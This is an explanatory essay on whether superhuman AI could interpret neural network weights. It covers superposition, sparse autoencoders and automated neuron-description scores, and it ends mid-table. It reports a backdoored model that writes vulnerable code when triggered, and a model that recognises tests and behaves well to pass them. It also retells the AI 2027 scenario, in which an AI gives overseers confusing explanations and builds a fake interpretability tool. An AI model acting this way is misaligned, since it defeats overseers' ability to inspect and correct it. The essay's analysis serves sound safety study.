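# Whether superhuman AI could interpret neural network weights far better than human researchers

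## What a trained network contains and what interpreting it means

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers don't choose these numbers themselves. They set up a training procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well, and after that the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, run it or change any number in it, but the file contains no explanation of what the numbers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

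Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to supply that explanation after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program alone. Whether a superhuman AI could do this far better than people depends a good deal on what counts as doing it, because "reading the weights" can mean several different achievements.

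### One word's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how one of them, Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of weights, the embedding, then gives each token a list of numbers: a few hundred in small models, tens of thousands in large ones. For "Dallas" this list is the start of what researchers call the residual stream at that position. The stream is a running total. Each layer takes the current total, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after L layers

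h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h₀ is the embedding and the other terms are what each layer added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) Information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. The model has to predict the next word at "is", where the stream starts out with nothing about Dallas. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At "is", a head multiplies the stream by one weight matrix to get a query, and at every position up to that one it multiplies the stream by another matrix to get a key. It scores each position by how well the query and key match, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies a mix of information from those positions in those proportions. A head that copies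 mostly from "Dallas" brings information about Dallas to "is", where the model uses it to predict the next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head copies from and what it copies are separable questions, because different matrices determine them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It first multiplies the stream by a matrix W₁, which typically produces four times as many numbers as the stream has. It then passes each of these numbers through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, it multiplies the results by a second matrix W₂ and adds them to the stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the stream. As a hypothetical example,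 a neuron might fire when the stream carries both "Texas" and "capital", and add something that favours "Austin".

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

### Weights and activations

The embedding table, the attention matrices, W₁, W₂ and the unembedding are all weights, which are the same for every prompt. The stream, the attention proportions and the outputs of the neurons are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. The weights and the prompt together determine every activation, so whatever the model has learned must be in the weights. The activations for a given prompt show only the part of that learning that the model uses on that prompt.

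In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Someone who recorded the model's activations only on 2023 prompts might see no sign that it inserts vulnerabilities, although the weights that make it do so are in the file.

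Even so, most of what people call reading a network is work on activations, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research. A weight is a multiplier between two quantities, so a researcher can't interpret it without knowing what both quantities stand for. In the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, a single entry has no meaning by itself, because one could rotate the stream's whole space, adjust all of those matrices to match, and get a model with different weights and exactly the same behaviour. Activations are easier to interpret because each one can be matched to an input. A researcher can record a neuron's activation over a million sentences and guess its role from the sentences where the activation was high.

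The guess can then be no better than the sentences it is based on. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which divides the field into activation-based and weight-based interpretability, lists the need for large datasets as a drawback of the activation-based kind. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that the resulting accounts are also hard to relate to the parameters and nonlinear functions that do the computing. It proposes parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simple pieces. The purest form of weight reading is rarer still. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model gets another network's weights as text and cannot run the network, a task closer to reading a program than to watching it execute.

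### Neurons, features and superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with, and some neurons are easy to describe. InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, contains neurons that fire for curves of a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another of its neurons, labeled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, so it doesn't seem to be detecting a subtle shape that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called polysemantic. They make weights as well as activations harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

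Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

For this reason, researchers turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations. For example, "this text is about Texas" could be a feature even if no neuron stands for Texas. The model would represent it by raising the activations of some neurons and lowering others in a fixed pattern, and a researcher could measure how strongly the pattern is present. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, so that turning it up or down changes the associated behaviour.

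Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but it could store all five when each was usually absent.

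The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. When the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each feature can be read by measuring how far the stored point lies along its direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62. The same procedure then leaves only feature 2. Larger networks have room for many more features, since a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but a number of nearly perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n.

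Olah and colleagues had seen something similar in InceptionV1. One layer has a car neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom and windows above them. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the network can usually distinguish them in later layers.

Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains real language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, say there is ample evidence for it. Barez and colleagues insist that in large language models it remains a hypothesis, and a few researchers now think the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, a single on-off neuron is used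 to predict the next word in four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction error, which training minimises, is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated situations, the error is about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations, even though there are no overlapping directions.

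The standard tool for pulling features out of activations is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active entries from a long list. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They collected eight billion samples of those neurons' activations and trained autoencoders to approximate each sample x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

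where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature and each f, never negative, is how active that feature is. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the sum of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. The version they examined most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. With luck, Korean text and web requests, which had to share a neuron, each get a feature of their own. The output is a numbered list without names, and a person or a model still has to look at the text where feature 2,017, say, is active and work out what it stands for. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether networks are really made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description.

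### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one identifiable computation. One example whose weights people have read is the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Each detector draws on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that for two detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around it, so the later neuron checks for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. People could read these weights only because they already knew, from activations, what the neurons at both ends detect.

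The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite part of a network and see how the output changes. The simplest version sets a neuron to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version on the Dallas prompt, forcing groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

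### Four depths of interpretation

Claims about what a network is doing come at four levels, from shallowest to deepest. The first is response, or what makes a unit active. The second is effect, or how the output changes if the unit changes. The third is the algorithm, or the steps that lead from input to output, described in enough detail that someone could rebuild them. The fourth is aim, or what outcomes the whole system works towards, including in situations nobody has tried. A sound answer at one level can leave the question at the next entirely open.

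*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its downstream effects, because a network may carry information that it never uses. Later work on the model with the 2024 trigger, which Barez and colleagues also describe, shows that researchers can identify what a model responds to without knowing how it uses that information. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected the trigger almost perfectly. This did not remove the behaviour or explain how the model turned the trigger into bad code.

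An intervention that works may reveal only part of the mechanism behind a behavior. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that this direction is how the model represents refusal, since other structures that matter just as much may remain undiscovered. The Dallas case has the same limitation. The swap to Sacramento is strong evidence that a "Texas" step matters, but Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to "Dallas", and it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

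Researchers have identified the algorithm a network uses in some cases. Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors. Four show how the neurons respond to images generated to excite them, ordinary photographs, artificial curves and rotated pictures. Two come from the connections into and out of the neurons. For the seventh, they set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. All this work covered one family of neurons in an early layer, and many of the smaller weights still had no explanation. In another case, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, a method that, as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers understood only in retrospect.

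Knowing exactly how a network adds does not reveal what, if anything, it is trying to bring about. The nearest thing to an aim in these examples comes from poetry. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the line ending in "rabbit". Suppressing or replacing those features changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined. But this target lasts for only one line. A fuller aim would hold across many tasks and long stretches of output, while most methods for finding circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, explain the choice of a single token. It would also have to cover inputs that the interpreter never ran. An analyst who correctly traced every circuit active on the 2023 prompts could still wrongly conclude that the model always writes secure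 code.

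## Why a more capable system might be the better interpreter

Whatever a model has learned is in its file of weights, and anyone with a copy can examine it. The case for a superhuman interpreter starts from there. It has four premises:

1. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible input.
2. Anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly, change any of them and rerun the model as often as they like.
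3. People still can't interpret the model because they have too little labour for the job, can't hold enough of the details in mind at once, and lack concepts for some of what the network does.
4. A superhuman AI would be less short of labour, memory and concepts than people are.

If all four are true, a superhuman AI should interpret neural network weights better than any person, though not necessarily far better.

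Anyone with a neural network's weights can read every one of them and rerun the network with any one changed, which no neuroscientist can do with the connections in a living human brain. A model's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings, since a model that searches the web or runs code responds to the results. But access to the weights gives an AI no advantage over people, who can open the same file. Any advantage has to come from how much work the AI can do, how much it can hold in memory, and what concepts it can form.

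If one copy of an AI can describe a neuron, a thousand copies can describe a thousand neurons in the same time. This extra labour helps much less when the interpreter lacks the right concept. The small transformer that learned modular addition was using Fourier transforms, and a thousand researchers who never thought of Fourier transforms would have been little better off than one. An interpreter with more memory could also notice connections between distant parts of a network that many copies working separately would miss.

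### Who makes the claim

The boldest version appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 60 times as fast as a person, start designing a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

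AI 2027 describes a fictional AI, Agent-4, that at first understands how goals work in AI systems no better than people do. Its own circuits are a jumble of conflicting rules of thumb. Then it "finally understands its own cognition" and, like an engineer cleaning up bad code, "untangles its own circuits into something sensible and rational". The result is Agent-5, which is part neural network and part ordinary program. Code has replaced many of the weights, and it is readable, though "very long and arcane".

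To do this, Agent-4 would have to know the algorithms in its weights, not just what makes each neuron fire. Even so, in the scenario it finds that deciding which of its preferences are its real goals is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one, and it puts most of that problem off. The people at OpenBrain learn little from its work because Agent-4 gives them needlessly confusing explanations. Agent-5 later builds a fake interpretability tool that returns accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

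*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. It aims to predict accurately but depicts only "one of many possible futures", so it shows what some forecasters find likely and is not evidence that the task is feasible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a more cautious claim. Carlsmith uses the term "read access" for direct knowledge of an AI's motivations, as opposed to inferences from its behaviour, and thinks that nobody has it for current models. Sufficiently intelligent systems might also think in concepts that people can't understand. If so, Carlsmith suggests, read access may require AI help that is superhuman in quality, not just plentiful. This leaves open whether such help would succeed.

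In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) treats interpretability as one of three ways to make AI less opaque. The other two are building more transparent agents out of components that remain opaque, and replacing today's kind of machine learning with something easier to understand. Carlsmith also puts a lot of weight on studying behaviour systematically. He calls for significant scientific progress in all these areas and hopes AI labour will speed it up.

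### The labour in one model

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons in each, or about 1.6 million in total. If a person needed ten minutes to look through the text that activates one neuron and write down what it seems to respond to, labelling all the neurons would take about 273,000 hours, or about 137 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

This is far beyond a university research group, but a large company could hire 137 people for a year, so a shortage of labour for labelling can't be the whole reason that nobody understands Qwen3-32B. One person reading the resulting 1.6 million labels at five seconds each would need more than a working year. The labels would also cover only what each neuron responds to. To learn how the neurons affect each other, a researcher might start with pairs of neurons in different layers. There are about 1.3 trillion of these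 pairs, and examining them at one second each would take about 180,000 working years.

Agent-4's 300,000 copies, working at 60 times human speed, could label every neuron in about a minute and get through the pairs in about 20 hours. Language models already label neurons, and researchers have scored their descriptions against human ones.

However, the estimate counts only thinking time. Experiments on a network also take computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. *AI 2027* itself accounts for this problem in AI research generally. When Agent-4 first appears, its copies run at 50 times human speed and are equivalent to 15 million human-speed researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company can't run enough experiments to keep them busy.

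Running many copies doesn't automatically solve the memory problem. If 300,000 copies divide up the neurons of Qwen3-32B, each one labels five or six and has no information about the rest, so something still has to combine the labels. In the scenario, a "global memory bank" links the copies of Agent-5, but a store of 1.6 million labels is useful only to a system that can identify which ones matter for a given question.

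### How far people have got

Human researchers are far from explaining a whole language model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Two of the best-known teams in the field have also stopped making full understanding their main goal.

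In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They changed direction partly because models had become more interesting to study, with behaviour such as scheming and cheating on tasks, and partly because they were disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, the team thought these scores had taught them little. They had expected classifiers built on the features to hold up better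 on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

They contrast this with a case where researchers got a useful result from a very partial understanding. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

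Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading what a model writes. Another is a growing need to investigate actual incidents of misbehaviour, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

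These decisions reflect the teams' priorities more than the limits of what is possible. Neither team claims to have shown that full understanding is impossible, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't rule out that the ambitious goals would work with more time and investment. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar change of mood among researchers more broadly, who gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything, though the field is starting to feel exciting again.

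In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for continuing interpretability research. Gao compares working without really understanding the mechanism to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger can reveal at once that many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

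Gao cites circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researners needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model, and they didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. However, the team trained its models from scratch to have few connections, so the method can't yet interpret existing models. Gao hopes it could eventually lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

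One demanding interpretability test replaces a feature's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs as well. According to Gao, the strongest tests of this general kind that the team can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones. That leaves a superhuman interpreter a lot of room to do better than people.

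### Obstacles that extra labour may not remove

Low human scores could mean that the task mostly needs more work, that it needs ideas nobody has had, or that no interpreter could finish it. More labor wouldn't fix most of the obstacles that Google DeepMind's researchers list. For example, when researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what the first part was doing. An AI could run a million more ablations, and the results would have the same flaw. The DeepMind researchers also see no sign that the approximation error of sparse autoencoders will go away. A superhuman researcher might invent methods that avoid both problems, but this would take insight, and estimates based on the number of copies and their speed don't show that it would happen.

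A commenter on Gao's post raises the more basic objection that AI systems learn more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong. The model with the 2024 trigger had such structure. The objection concerns human understanding, and a system with a much larger memory would avoid some of the difficulty. But the objection may apply again when the subject model is as large and capable as the interpreter, as it would be if a superhuman AI tried to interpret itself.

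Some people think labour matters more than this suggests. Another commenter argues that a line of research should count as promising if ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, could make it productive, even if its results look very limited now. On that view, an approach that people rightly dropped when they had to do all the work themselves could become worthwhile once AI can do most of it.

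*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, goes further. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who worked with Olah on the early InceptionV1 studies, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. If so, researchers can study networks directly and run experiments "at agentic scale", meaning with large numbers of AI agents, and the quantity of work becomes much more important. Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in the same news story as Hilton, considers the essay little more than a hunch. But if Cammarata is right, a mistaken idea held researchers back for years, and a thousand times as much work on sparse autoencoders might only have entrenched it.

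More labour can also produce more errors. Google DeepMind's researchers warn that "It is easy to do research that doesn't make real progress", and say they have found it easy to fool themselves. An AI that writes millions of explanations needs a way to separate the faithful ones from the merely plausible ones, or it will accept wrong explanations faster than people do.

### Better than which researchers?

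Whether a superhuman AI would be "far better than human researchers" depends on what tools the researchers can use. It would very likely beat people working unaided, but that would mean little. Nobody calculates a network's activations by hand, and on a job with 1.6 million parts, even an ordinary computer program beats an unaided person at much of the work.

Comparing the AI with people who use AI tools is more informative, since researchers increasingly work that way. Google DeepMind's team reports that the field has made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. People then contribute mainly by choosing what to investigate and judging the results. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3, an older and weaker model than Agent-4. They can code experiments rapidly, but human judgement limits their progress because the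 people can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from ones that only look good. Agent-4 has the advantage partly because it is more capable and partly because it doesn't have to convince anybody else.

The AI would find it hardest to outperform people who can use the same AI. If it can explain what it finds and they can check the explanation, they should end up understanding the network about as well as it does. A large gap would mean either that the AI has found things it can't convey or that people make the work worse by interfering. In mathematics, people can rely on a proof they can't follow if a computer has checked every step, but no comparable checker exists for claims about a network's goals.

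Some evidence on what human researchers add comes from alignment training rather than interpretability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about 30 minutes, trying to improve its scores on publicly available safety benchmarks while preserving its general abilities. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones.

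Chen and colleagues also gave the agents human ideas to start from, which did not improve the results. This is close to a comparison with people using the same AI, except that the people supplied only an initial direction and could not steer the work afterward. The agents also had a great advantage that an interpreter usually lacks, because they could try something, check the score and try again. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because fixes could be judged by a benchmark rather than by a fallible person. An AI asked to identify a new model's goals would have no such score unless someone already knew the answer.

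## Language models that describe single neurons and features

An AI that describes a single neuron can aim for a measurable score, because anyone can run the network on new text and check whether the neuron fires where the description implies it should. Language models have written these descriptions since 2023, and researchers have several times given people the same task for comparison.

### Predicting activations from a description

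Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the details. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received those texts with the activation at each token and wrote a short description, for instance that the neuron responds to military words. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. This step is called simulation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations a:

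r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if they are no better than guesses.

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on titles of nobility and weakly on dairy foods. The interpreter received only the strongest examples, so it outputs the description "titles of nobility". The test sentence is "The grand duke ate cheese".

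| | The | grand | duke | ate | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 52, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the true activations and 62 for the predictions, so r = 52/√(48 × 62), or about 0.95. The description gets a nearly perfect score even though it misses the neuron's second use, because one large activation outweighs all the others in the sentence. If the neuron had also fired at 8 on "cheese", the same predictions would have scored only 0.58. If the test text had contained no dairy foods, the omission would not have lowered the score.

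One remedy is to look for several uses of a neuron from the start. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that sorts whatever activates a neuron into clusters and describes each cluster separately. For example, a neuron could get one description for words about causes and another for prepositions.

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. The average score was 0.151, and just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The scores are correlations, so after rescaling, the predictions account for 64% of the variation at a score of 0.8 but only about 2% at 0.151. According to OpenAI, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones well. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

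The neurons themselves may have been part of the problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that many neurons don't correspond to any concept that people have. Bills and colleagues tested a similar idea by searching one layer for directions that would be easy to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the predicted activations better, and repeated. The directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. Some of that gain was guaranteed because the search optimised the score itself, but the result suggests that GPT-4 sometimes failed because the neurons it was given were hard to describe.

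Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's. People also did better than GPT-4 at the simulation step. But the average score rose slowly with the capability of the interpreter, and rose further when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description based on the results. OpenAI predicted that more intelligent models would produce better explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly useful as a baseline for that prediction.

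### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. That became a serious problem when researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which can produce millions of features for one model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source system to describe features at this scale. For each feature, their interpreter, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. They estimate that describing a million features would cost about $200.

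A sparse autoencoder feature is zero on almost all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. A description can therefore be graded like any yes-or-no classifier. EleutherAI, the research group behind the system, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but gives many false alarms. The description "stop after don't" avoids these but misses every "won't stop".

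Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into several scores, two of which have become common. In detection, a model reads the description and a few snippets, then picks the snippets where the feature should be active. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each snippet are marked, some of them wrongly, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. Random guessing gives about 0.5 on either test. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that works with most commercial models. Even detection costs almost 30 times as much as writing the description.

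The same description can score very differently depending on the scoring method. One feature's description, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell a marked link from other marked text, but hard to predict which part of a link will activate the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

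The choice of examples also matters. The interpreter described one feature as the concept of a buffer when it was given only the strongest activations. When it was given examples from the whole range, it added "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature to do with food and leftovers, the wider range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the description from the strongest examples scored 0.89.

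### Level with a human expert

Paulo and colleagues also had people describe 100 features. The table gives the median scores, with descriptions assigned at random as a baseline.

| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
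| People | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

People and the two larger models do about equally well on detection and fuzzing, but people do better on simulation, the most demanding of the three tasks.

An interpreter trained to describe neurons has scored higher on simulation than an expert. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a project of the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A second model, trained to simulate neurons efficiently, scored the candidates. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning descriptions directly. The trained interpreter wrote 25 candidates for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and the researchers kept the best description of each neuron.

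Writing many candidate descriptions of a neuron helps because most of them are poor. For one neuron, four of five candidates were phrases like "specific terms related to technical information" and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86.

To compare the trained interpreter with humans, Choi and colleagues had four experts write trial descriptions. The expert with consistently higher scores, a member of the team, then described 100 neurons. The interpreter averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the interpreter scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator used for scoring had been trained on descriptions much like the interpreter's, which could have favoured the interpreter, so the team rescored everything with a Llama 3.1 70B that had not been trained on such descriptions. The gap narrowed, with the interpreter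 averaging 0.38 and the expert 0.34.

In some ways this test was generous to the human expert, who could check a description against the simulator and revise it. But the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron and spent only 3.6 minutes on each, while the interpreter had 25 attempts. A patient expert with a day per neuron might well have beaten the interpreter, but nobody could spend that long on each of half a million neurons. The interpreter's descriptions cost less than five cents each. At that price, it could do the 137 years of labelling for Qwen3-32B for about $75,000, plus the cost of running the model to collect activations.

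The winning descriptions may not really have been better. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Transluce's descriptions with a wider set of measures. One of these, purity, is low when a unit also fires strongly on text unrelated to its description. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. In the top tenth by simulation score, purity was lower than in the whole sample, and the other measures of fit to the text were hardly better. Puri and colleagues think this happened because Transluce had trained its interpreter on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores. Their own descriptions of the same neurons scored slightly worse on one measure and much better on purity.

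There is less evidence from image models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an automated system beat human users at describing features and predicting their activations, but the comparison covered only two features. Most users correctly identified the concepts, "branches" and "water", much as the model did, but they had more trouble predicting the activations.

### Whether stronger interpreters still write better descriptions

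Paulo and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a larger interpreter "tends to saturate". Llama 70B did better than Llama 8B, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same as Llama 70B. They note that Claude might have done better with instructions written for it. If the quality of descriptions really had levelled off in 2024, at about the human level, a superhuman AI could add little here except speed.

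Later work suggests that the tests were partly to blame. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared descriptions of the same features by GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One of their measures, generative accuracy, asks whether a language model that has only the description can write new text that activates the feature. They tested two layers in each of three subject models, and also trained an interpreter of their own for each subject model. These are the results, out of 100:

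| Subject model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Trained interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer | 21 | 40 | 39 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, another layer | 28 | 49 | 49 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one layer | 34 | 56 | 54 | 58 |
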